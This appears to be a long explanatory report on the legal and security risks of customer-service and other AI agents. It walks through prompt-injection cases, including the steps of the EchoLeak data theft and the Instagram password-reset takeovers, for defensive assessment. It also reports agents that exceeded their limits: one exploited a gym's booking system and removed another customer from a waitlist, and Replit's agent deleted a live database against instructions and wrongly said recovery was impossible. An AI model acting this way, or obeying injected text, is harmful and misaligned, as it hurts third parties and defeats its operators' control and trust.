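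A German case from 2026 comes from a higher court and is better documented than Cursor's. Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, had a website chatbot that made appointments and answered questions. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), the chatbot described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title that neither doctor held. After the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW complained, the company admitted the error in April 2025, called it a regrettable technical mistake and changed the chatbot to prevent a repeat. But it would not sign a formal undertaking to stop, and the association sued.

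On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such statements. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. The ruling was not final as of June, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

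The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result. A user surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about a university, and the chatbot gave the wrong location for its main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to SUD.UA's *ШІ пообіцяв користувачу $14000, якщо його інформація буде фейком*, a Ukrainian news report, the court held that an AI system has no legal capacity, so its promise was not a binding offer from the provider. The court also found that the developer had met its duties through user agreements and warnings about errors. But a company's support agent is much closer to the airline chatbot that Moffatt asked about the airline's own fares than to a general-purpose chatbot answering a question about an unrelated university.

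English courts have yet to settle the matter, and official guidance in Britain differs on whether to treat an agent like an employee. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Breaches can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, rejects the comparison with employees for private claims for damages. It reasons that a company can be vicariously liable (liable for someone else's wrong) only if that someone is a legal person, which an AI agent is not, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains.

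The Taskforce still expects that a court would usually treat what a website chatbot tells customers as the business's own statement. But Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the court would look for negligence in the company's decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the wrong answer itself. Test records and review logs could therefore help a company defend a damages claim, but they would help less against a regulator that treats the agent's mistake like an employee's.

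### Promises that nobody authorized

A misrepresentation claim compensates a customer for a loss, but to hold the company to a promise, the customer usually has to show that whoever made it had authority. That authority can be actual, meaning the company permitted the promise, or apparent, meaning the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe it did.

Suppose the support agent at the online retailer described earlier promises a customer 80% off a $1,000 television. Its instructions forbid discounts, so it has no actual authority to make that promise. If it has apparent authority, the retailer must still sell the television for $200. If it doesn't, and the retailer refunds whatever the customer paid, the customer may have lost almost nothing and so have little to claim.

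Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority should cover chatbots, because the company chooses the tool, brands it and presents it as customer service, while the customer cannot tell which promises are genuine. In its example, taken from a February 2026 Reddit post, a customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. After an hour of haggling, this customer would struggle to claim a reasonable belief that the discount was genuine, but someone who received the same code in the first reply would have a better case.

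Whether courts will accept Hinojosa's argument is unsettled. Rivers did not need apparent authority to decide for Moffatt, and the Hangzhou court refused to treat a chatbot's promise as the provider's. Even if courts reject the argument, a company could still be at risk, because an unauthorized statement can mislead a customer or cause someone to miss a legal deadline, as Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out.

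### Would a disclaimer help?

A disclaimer helps most when the answers are general and the user has reason to doubt them. Warnings counted in the developer's favor in Hangzhou but did not help Google in Munich, where a regional court held that the company's AI search summaries were its own content (LG München I, 2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defense that users can check for themselves. But the harm in Munich was to businesses that the summaries described falsely. Those businesses had not relied on the answers, so a warning to readers could not have protected them.

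Air Canada's link to the correct policy was arguably better than a disclaimer, since the customer could reach the right answer in one click, but it made no difference. In Mondaq's analysis, a disclaimer is one fact among several. A general warning carries less weight if the chatbot is in an official app, has access to the customer's account, invites important questions, answers without qualification and makes it hard to reach an employee.

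By that test, a line about possible errors could give the retailer some protection for its public FAQ bot. It would give much less for the support agent, because that agent addresses a logged-in customer by name and gives a specific refund deadline. A narrower notice would probably work better, though no notice makes the answers more accurate. If the chat window states that only an employee can approve a discount, a customer will have a harder time arguing that the company made the agent look authorized to give one.

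### Vulnerable customers and unequal treatment

The same wrong answer can cost one customer a few dollars and harm another far more. Moffatt was newly bereaved and flying the next day. A patient who chooses a surgeon because of an invented title takes a physical risk, and a customer in debt who is given the wrong payment date may default. The Competition and Markets Authority wants businesses to correct errors especially quickly when an agent deals with vulnerable people. An agent often cannot tell which customers are vulnerable, so the company should decide in advance which subjects, such as bereavement, illness or debt, need extra care.

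Bad advice can be hard to prove afterwards. A customer of the Dutch bank bunq could not use her savings for more than two months. She blamed incorrect and incomplete advice from the bank's chatbots, as well as poor help from the bank. In March 2026 Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, upheld part of her complaint but awarded no damages. She had also complained about a late reply to a data-protection request, so her partial success does not by itself show that the chatbots were wrong.

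Unequal treatment is even harder to detect. If an agent gives way to pressure, as in the British discount story, persistent customers get more than polite ones with the same rights. Customers who write in a second language may get a vaguer answer. Complaints will rarely reveal this, because a customer who gets the worse answer does not see the better one. The retailer can test for it by sending the agent the same refund request in different languages, tones and levels of fluency, and comparing the decisions.

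### No route to a person

In October 2025 the Dutch privacy and competition regulators warned companies against letting chatbots replace human contact. DutchNews' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025) reports that consumer law already requires direct and effective communication, and that the regulators also object to evasive answers. The privacy regulator says customers must always be able to speak to a representative, according to SpaceDaily.

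An agent can harm a customer by failing to pass a message to the right team, even when all its answers are accurate. A customer who types "I dispute this transaction" may be exercising a legal right, so the message needs to reach the team that handles disputes. Mondaq's analysis illustrates this with two American banking rules. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer can start the bank's error procedure with a qualifying notice, even an oral one. Regulation Z, which covers credit, generally requires a written notice of a billing error, sent to a designated address and received within 60 days of the first statement that contains the error. A chat message might therefore count as notice for an electronic transfer but not for a credit billing error. If the agent says it has opened a dispute when it has not, the customer may miss the 60-day deadline.

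### When the customer is software

The "customer" may also be an AI agent. In October 2026, major American banks said they had found personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that customers had often handed over their usernames and passwords, against the banks' terms of service. Some agents reportedly went beyond their owners' instructions. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), a senior bank official said banks struggle to distinguish agents that customers have authorized from agents that have gone rogue. This coverage largely repeats a single report by the news site Axios and includes no count of harmful transactions.

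Several banks have restricted such agents, and many limit certain tools to reading account data. The chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab now expects a daily report on how many times the firm has blocked an agent, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Robinhood, another brokerage, gives agents separate accounts with isolated funds, set limits and a kill switch, although the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Separate accounts seem the better long-term approach where a company can afford them, because customers have less reason to share a password when their agent has official access.

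A customer's agent can also harm other customers. In August 2026, an Australian man named Andrew described asking his AI assistant to get him a place in a full gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Andrew asked the agent to reverse this, but it could not.

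The story rests mainly on Andrew's account and the agent's messages. If it is accurate, the gym's software lacked a basic hard control, and anyone with some technical skill could have exploited the same gap. Few people would bother for a gym class, but an agent may try it as another way to finish the task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising online services to expect agents that find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. It also advised them to scan their software and authenticate users properly.

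The risks of a conversation also change when the customer is an AI agent. Such an agent could haggle in hundreds of chats at once, whereas a person needs patience to haggle for even an hour. The human customer may never learn of a disclaimer that only their agent reads. The retailer should therefore test its support agent against automated customers. It should also limit refunds and discounts per account, since a customer can easily evade a per-conversation limit by starting a new conversation.

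### What to examine

The assessor should start with the statements customers might rely on and decide where each kind of answer will come from. For the retailer, the result might look like this.

| Subject | What is at stake | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, how to use the website | Usually a small inconvenience | The agent, writing from the help pages |
| Returns policy, fees, warranty terms | The customer may buy because of the answer | Approved text, which ordinary code inserts word for word |
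| Whether this order qualifies for a refund | A correct policy wrongly applied to one customer | Code that checks the dates and terms; the agent passes on the result |
| Discounts and exceptions | A promise the company may have to keep | Preset offers only; otherwise an employee |
| Product safety | Injury | A fixed warning, then an employee |
| Disputes, cancellations and complaints | The message may start a legal deadline | A logged handover to the responsible team |

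Fixed text is safer only while it is correct. If Air Canada's chatbot did follow an old script, the error was in the script. The retailer should therefore draw the chat answer and the web page from the same stored copy of the policy, so that any change appears in both.

Some handovers should not depend on the model's judgment. Customers should always see a button for reaching an employee, and ordinary code can forward messages that contain words such as "dispute" or "injured", while the model flags less obvious cases. Requests to change account details also need care, as the Meta account takeovers described later show. The retailer also needs employees available to take over. If it hands over 3% of its 50,000 monthly conversations and each takes ten minutes, that is 250 hours of work a month, or about one and a half full-time employees. The employee should receive the transcript, including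 anything the agent has already promised.

To find wrong answers, the company should regularly review real conversations as well as complaints, because a customer who believes an invented policy has no reason to complain yet. Once a reviewer finds an error, the company should correct its source, search the logs for other customers who received the same answer, and decide what it owes them. Air Canada noted the fault in its chatbot but refused to compensate the customer, and ended up paying anyway. If an invented returns policy appeared in one of every 200 of the retailer's conversations, 250 customers a month would receive it. Honoring it at $60 each would cost $15,000 for every month the error went unnoticed. The retailer might recover some of that from the model's supplier, but only if its contract allows it.

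## What can go wrong when an agent reads sensitive data?

An agent that reads sensitive data can do harm with an accurate answer if the wrong person receives it. The company may not notice, because its own copy of the data is still intact. Data can leak in four ways. The agent may show a user something that user should not see. It may combine harmless records to infer something sensitive. Its memory or logs may carry one customer's data to another. Hostile text may also make the agent send data out.

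### Leaks that need no attacker

The retailer's support agent reads orders through its own service account. If that account can open every order in the database, a customer who mistypes her order number could be told a stranger's name, address and parcel contents. Instructing the agent to discuss only the customer's own orders would usually prevent this, but the database itself would not block the lookup. Someone could also collect addresses by deliberately entering other people's order numbers. The agent would then be a confused deputy, a program that misuses its access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

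Correct permissions do not always prevent leaks. IMDA notes that an agent can disclose data because it fails to recognize that the data is sensitive. For example, an employee might ask an internal search agent how the company sets salaries, and the agent might answer from a pay spreadsheet that someone saved years ago in a folder open to all staff. The employee always had permission to open that file but would probably never have found it without the agent.

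Records that aren't sensitive individually can support a sensitive inference when an agent combines them. Suppose a contractor on the retailer's support team asks an internal agent to summarize a customer's account. One record shows an order for expensive jewelry, another gives the home address, and a delivery note asks the courier to leave parcels with a neighbor until the 14th. Anyone reading the summary could infer that there is jewelry in the house and nobody home. The contractor could have worked this out by hand, but an agent could do it for thousands of customers in an afternoon. An access review that considers one type of record at a time would miss this risk.

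An agent's memory can also expose one customer's data to another. Suppose the retailer lets its agent save notes on how it solved difficult cases. The agent helps a woman whose former husband keeps taking her parcels, and its note includes the address of the sister who now receives them. Weeks later, another customer reports a stolen parcel. The software retrieves the note as a similar case, and the agent offers to send the replacement to the sister's address. Logs can spread data too, for instance when developers copy real transcripts into a test system that more people can open. The risk grows when several agents work together, because they share context, memory and intermediate results. IMDA warns that sensitive data may then end up in a log or with a less secure agent.

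### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

The fourth route depends on prompt injection, which is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one stretch of text. The application can label where the company's instructions end and a retrieved document begins, but the labels are text too. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority. This works most of the time, but the model learns only a tendency, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that defeats it. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

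An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds in data, because many are legitimate. For example, it needs to take into account a delivery note that reads "leave it behind the gate" or a line on a help page about asking the customer for a photo of the damage. Whether the agent should act on an instruction depends on who wrote it and what authority that person has, and the agent cannot determine either from the wording alone.

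Developers can wrap outside text in tags and tell the model never to follow commands inside them. This probably helps, but the model may fail to follow that instruction too. Filters that look for suspicious text can also fail, since an attacker can keep rephrasing the same request. Some vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can try again.

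An attacker can type an injection into the chat or plant it in something the agent will read later, such as an email or a web page. The second method, called indirect injection, is the greater worry when an agent can access private data, because the attacker needs no account and the victim may be someone else. It may also succeed more often. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct attacks but a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Buyers should therefore ask whether a vendor's figure covers direct or indirect attacks.

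### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary request to a colleague to compile project files, so Microsoft's injection filter does not flag it.
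2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and puts everything into one prompt.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and includes an image in its answer, with confidential data written into the image's web address. Microsoft's software removed ordinary outside links from answers, but the attack used a less common way of writing a link, which the software missed.
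4. The employee's software tries to load the image. It would normally block an unapproved site, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the data in it.

The employee clicked nothing and saw, at most, what looked like a broken image. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it.

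The attack put at risk whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee, which the United Nations University (UNU) lists as emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so it would have passed the usual test of an agent's permissions. Those permissions limited the loss to one person's files but did not prevent it.

As far as anyone knows, the attack harmed no customer. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says attackers did not access user data. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, since their monitoring might have shown only a request to a Microsoft address. EchoLeak is therefore strong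 evidence that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that thefts were happening.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and their company's device monitoring might not have recorded it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

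Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes that style of link, and embedded images, from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Vendors usually respond this way, by blocking the route through which data leaked. The model can still follow instructions in an email, so someone may find another route. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with private data in a link, though the user had to click it. Aim Labs found EchoLeak about six months after that fix.

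Reddy and Gujral estimate which defenses would have stopped the final theft. They expect that limits on where data can be sent, such as a strict list of approved sites, would have worked, and so would requiring a person's approval before Copilot uses outside content. They doubt that tagging outside text would be enough by itself. They ran no experiments, so these are judgments, and one is inconsistent. In their table, they predict that the theft would succeed even if Copilot used only internal sources by default, but in the text they write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second claim is more convincing, because a model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its prompt.

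### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak needed private files, a stranger's email and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta and advises users to avoid it entirely. The third part is easy to overlook because an agent that cannot send email can still send data out if it can load an image, request a web page or show a link that someone might click.

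A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It let an agent read comments that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes that others could see. Vendors can repair their own products, but they cannot protect a company that connects one vendor's email tool to another's web browser. The person who connects the tools may be an employee with no security training.

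Meta's Rule of Two, described earlier, broadens the third ingredient to include changing things as well as communicating. Meta also shows how an agent can give up one of the three properties and still be useful. An email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or write only to trusted recipients. A travel assistant could search the web and use a customer's private details if a person confirms each booking and the agent opens only web addresses returned by a trusted source. That restriction on addresses would have blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out, since the model composed the address that carried the data. An agent can also change its properties partway through a session, for example by researching on the open web, then losing its outside connections before it opens internal files.

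The retailer's support agent has all three ingredients, as the kettle agent did. How data could leave depends on the attacker. A dishonest customer can receive it directly in the agent's reply. A gift sender who hides an instruction in a delivery note has a harder task, because the reply goes to the recipient. The sender could try to make the agent include an image in the reply, as in EchoLeak, or change the account's email address so that later order messages go to the sender.

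The retailer cannot stop customers from writing to its agent, but it can restrict the other two properties. Limiting the order lookup to the logged-in customer's orders, as in the kettle example, protects against the dishonest customer. If the chat window shows only plain text and customers change their email addresses on the account page instead of through the agent, the gift sender loses both ways of getting data out. The agent can still change something by issuing refunds, so these need their own reliable check, such as payment code that verifies the order.

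Both rules have gaps. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because his own trifecta covers only data theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". A refund agent that has no access to customer records would have that combination, and a stranger could still trick it into paying out money. Meta has since clarified the diagram and treats the rule as a minimum.

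The rule also applies to one session at a time, which is a problem for agents with memory. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and saves a summary. On Tuesday it reads the summary, then opens customer records and sends emails. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but Tuesday's has all three because the summary brought in the hostile text. An assessor therefore has to treat saved memory as untrusted if untrusted text went into it.

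A more basic problem is that both rules concern attackers, while three of the four leak routes don't require one. In March 2026, one of Meta's internal agents posted a reply on a company forum without human approval. The reply's bad advice set off a chain of events that exposed company and user data to unauthorized employees for about two hours, according to HackerNoobTips (2026). Meta reportedly gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The source is a tutorial rather than an incident report, so the details should be treated with some caution. But in this account, nobody injected instructions into the agent, and the data was exposed without the agent having to send it anywhere.

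### Taint tracing

The Rule of Two helps an assessor decide whether an agent has a dangerous combination, but not where in the system to break it. Taint tracing helps with that second decision by following untrusted text from where it enters to every place it could cause harm. IMDA recommends it for complex systems and refers readers to guidance from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the agency finalized that guidance on June 17, 2026, and it is voluntary. During the consultation on the draft, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore welcomed taint tracing but asked for more guidance on it (AmChamSG, 2026).

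The assessor first marks every source in the inventory's "who can send it text" field as tainted. Anything the model writes after reading tainted text is also tainted, including summaries and tool inputs, because nobody can tell which words the tainted text influenced. The assessor then follows each path until it reaches private data, an action or an exit, and looks for a hard control along the way. For the retailer, part of the result might look like this.

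| Untrusted text | Path | Possible harm | Hard control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's chat message | Prompt, then order lookup | The reply reveals a stranger's order | The lookup takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model |
| A gift sender's delivery note | Order record, prompt, then email change | Later order messages go to the sender | Remove the email tool; customers use the account page |
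| A gift sender's delivery note | Order record, prompt, then an image in the reply | The recipient's browser sends order details to the sender's site | The chat window shows plain text and no images |
| Either of these | Prompt, saved summary, then another customer's prompt | An instruction takes effect in someone else's conversation | Separate memory for each customer |

The last row is the easiest to miss because the text causes harm long after the conversation in which it arrived. A path may also lead through software outside the assessment. If a second agent reads the support transcripts each night to write a sales report, the delivery note reaches that agent and its tools too.

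Taint tracing finds the paths an attack could take, but it does not estimate how often attacks along them will succeed, and it is only as complete as the inventory. Its advantage is that it does not require guessing what an attacker will write. For example, if the chat window cannot display images, an attacker cannot make it load one, however the attack is worded.

### How often does injection succeed?

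Anthropic has published how often attacks succeed against several of its models. The rates vary widely with the setting, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards are on. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) report the July results for Claude Opus 5. Those results include a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which uses 1,130 indirect attacks in 28 scenarios.

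| Model and setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | None reported | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | None reported | 2.0% |
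| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | None reported | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, using a browser | Not reported | Off | 3.7% |
| Opus 5, using a browser | Not reported | On | 0 of 129 scenarios |

How well an agent resists attacks depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding task, but when it operated a screen, it usually failed given enough attempts. A vendor that quoted only the coding result would be accurate, but that result is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that clicks through web pages.

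An attacker has to beat both of Opus 5's safeguards, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that blocks risky actions before they happen. For a company that uses the model without them, the 3.7% figure is the relevant one. Even zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will face. They may not be, because real attackers can study a defense and adapt to it.

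Repeated attempts can turn a low rate into a likely breach. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, a company would need a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt. If one in a thousand of the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations contains an attack, the retailer faces 50 attempts a month. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% in a month and 70% in a year.

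In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the formula would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The results probably differ because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, so repeating an attack on a resistant scenario achieves little. The formula therefore overstates the risk for an average agent. But a company's agent may resemble one of the weak scenarios, and the company cannot tell from an average rate whether it does.

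Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, as summarized by Willison) tested 12 published defenses against injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). Most had attack success rates near zero in their original published results. When attackers could observe the results and revise their attempts, they broke most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. In a contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, people defeated all 12. Models have improved since, as the Opus 5 results show, but a defense's score against last year's attacks still does little to predict how well it will withstand someone trying to beat it.

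The choice of headline can also mislead. Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, one of the best results. Yet Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Its researchers say Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model discloses this decline, but under a reassuring headline.

These figures date quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a newer model, in September. An assessor should look up the current card for the exact model in use and record the setting, the attempts and the safeguards along with the rate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* also cautions that the absence of observed failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

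### Examining an agent's access to data

An assessor can start with the data the task needs. To report an order's status, the retailer's agent needs the items, the dispatch date and the expected delivery date, but not the street address, the phone number or last year's purchases, so the lookup tool should return only the necessary fields. The agent also rarely needs the delivery note. If ordinary code leaves the note out unless the customer asks about delivery instructions, gift senders can't use it to insert instructions into most conversations, however often the model would follow them.

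The assessor should next establish whose permissions apply at each lookup. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorized, so security teams need to verify on whose behalf it is acting. When the retailer's model requests order 48213, for example, code outside the model should add the customer's identity from the login and return nothing if the order belongs to someone else. The code should repeat this check at every lookup, since a customer may log out or hand over the device during a conversation. For internal agents, the assessor should also search for files that are open to more people than intended, like the pay spreadsheet, before the agent makes them easy to find.

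Investigators need records of what entered the prompt, where it came from and what left the system, and Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping them. But a year of full transcripts would leave the retailer holding 600,000 documents containing names, addresses and complaints. A reasonable compromise is to delete full transcripts after a short period, keep a longer record of which tools the agent used and when, and limit who can read either. Saved memory needs its own time limit, and the company should be able to delete one customer's data from it. The answers will also be useful wherever the law requires a privacy impact assessment.

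Finally, the assessor should list every way data can leave. Besides replies and emails, these include images, links, web searches (the query may contain private data), error reports, shared memory, other agents and the supplier's logs. A thief with a stolen OAuth token may also be able to take data without using the agent. To check the list, the assessor can create a fictitious customer with an address that appears nowhere else, let the agent handle that customer's orders for a few weeks, and then search for the address. If it turns up in a place the assessor hadn't listed, such as a supplier's error log, the assessor should add it.

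## What can go wrong when an agent can change accounts, payments or live systems?

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support agent for password resets. The agent could start a reset for any account, and the software behind it did not check where the reset link was going.

High-risk access can lead to harm when a check is missing, when an agent makes a mistake with access it is supposed to have, or when an attacker takes over a privileged tool. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a more capable model helps with only some of them.

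### The Instagram takeovers

Meta built the agent, called High Touch Support, for people locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the flaw. A user could ask the agent to email a password reset link. The software should have refused if the address the user gave did not match the one on the account. Because of a bug in "a separate code path", it sent the link to that address anyway. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone.

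The method took very little skill. In a video described by Krebs on Security (2026), an attacker uses a VPN to appear to be near the victim's home town, starts a password reset and chooses to chat with the agent. The attacker then asks the agent to link the account to a new email address, and the agent sends a one-time code to that address. Willison (2026) quotes one such request, which contains only a username, an email address, a promise to send the code and a thank-you.

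The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attacks. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned users that attackers might also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts linked to their Instagram accounts.

### What the filings settle

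The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on April 17 and which Meta discovered on May 31. Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication and had probably been accessed by an intruder. The total is a maximum because some of those logins may have been the owners' own, though some reports, including this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, treat it as a minimum.

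Citing internal Meta documents, Isaac and Tan (2026) report in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that the attacks affected about 34,000 accounts, and that attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The figure of 20,000 matches the filing. In the other 14,000 cases, attackers presumably tried a reset but did not get in.

The figure of 20,225 is probably a worldwide total, although Maine's listing does not specify this. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million residents, 67 of whom are possible victims. At the same rate, the whole United States would have fewer than 7,000.

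Early reports also disagreed about whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relayed researchers' claims that it had not, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* described it as "bypassed entirely". The filing contradicts this. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers also said their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication, and they had no obvious reason to play it down. The confusion may have come from the one-time code that the agent emailed to the attackers, which looks like a second factor but only proved that they could read their own inbox.

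Engadget cites reporting that Telegram users had discussed the method since March, so some abuse may predate April 17.

### Why a better model would not supply the missing check

The attack fits the definition of a confused deputy more closely than that of a prompt injection, because the agent used its own power to send reset links on behalf of someone with no right to one. The Decoder called it a prompt injection, but Willison thought it hardly qualified, and he has the better argument. The attackers openly asked for a password reset, which it was the agent's job to handle, and did not hide an instruction in data the agent was reading.

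The distinction affects which fix would work. A model that is harder to manipulate might help against prompt injection, but this model had only a username, an email address and a claim to own the account. A real owner who had lost access to an old inbox would write much the same message as an attacker, and no model can tell them apart from the words alone. A stricter model would turn both away or ask both for more evidence, which attackers can fake. According to a security blog cited by The Decoder, some attackers passed Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated selfie videos made from the victims' public photos.

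The correct address was in Meta's database. Ordinary code can compare it with the address in the request every time, regardless of what the user says. A model could make the same comparison if it had both addresses, but a persuasive user might still get it to accept the wrong one.

Meta, which has an interest in defending its agents, says the tool "worked properly". The attackers needed no clever wording, which supports this explanation, but it only rules out a fault in the model. Meta chose to let the agent start password resets through code that did not verify the address, and an assessor should treat the agent and every function it can call as one system. Tests of the model's resistance to injection would have missed this bug, while one ordinary request for a reset link to an address not on the account would have revealed it.

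A safer reset tool would take only a username and send the link to the address on file, so the model would have no address to fill in. This design does not help people who have lost access to their old inbox, who are among those who most need account recovery. For them, the software could ask for confirmation on a device the owner has used before. Failing that, it could send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before making the change, but this would delay owners trying to recover hacked accounts. Isaac and Tan report that Meta credits its automated support with a 30% rise last year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

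Meta could also have noticed the attacks sooner. They lasted 44 days, according to its own dates. No reset links should have been sent to addresses that weren't on the account, so an alarm for such links could have gone off at the first theft.

### Mistakes with valid access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, even though Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. Afterwards the agent wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

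This case had no attacker. Lemkin was entitled to give the agent instructions and would have passed an identity check. A more careful model might have helped, because the agent failed to follow a clear instruction. But that instruction was only text in a prompt, and nothing in the software prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which is a hard control.

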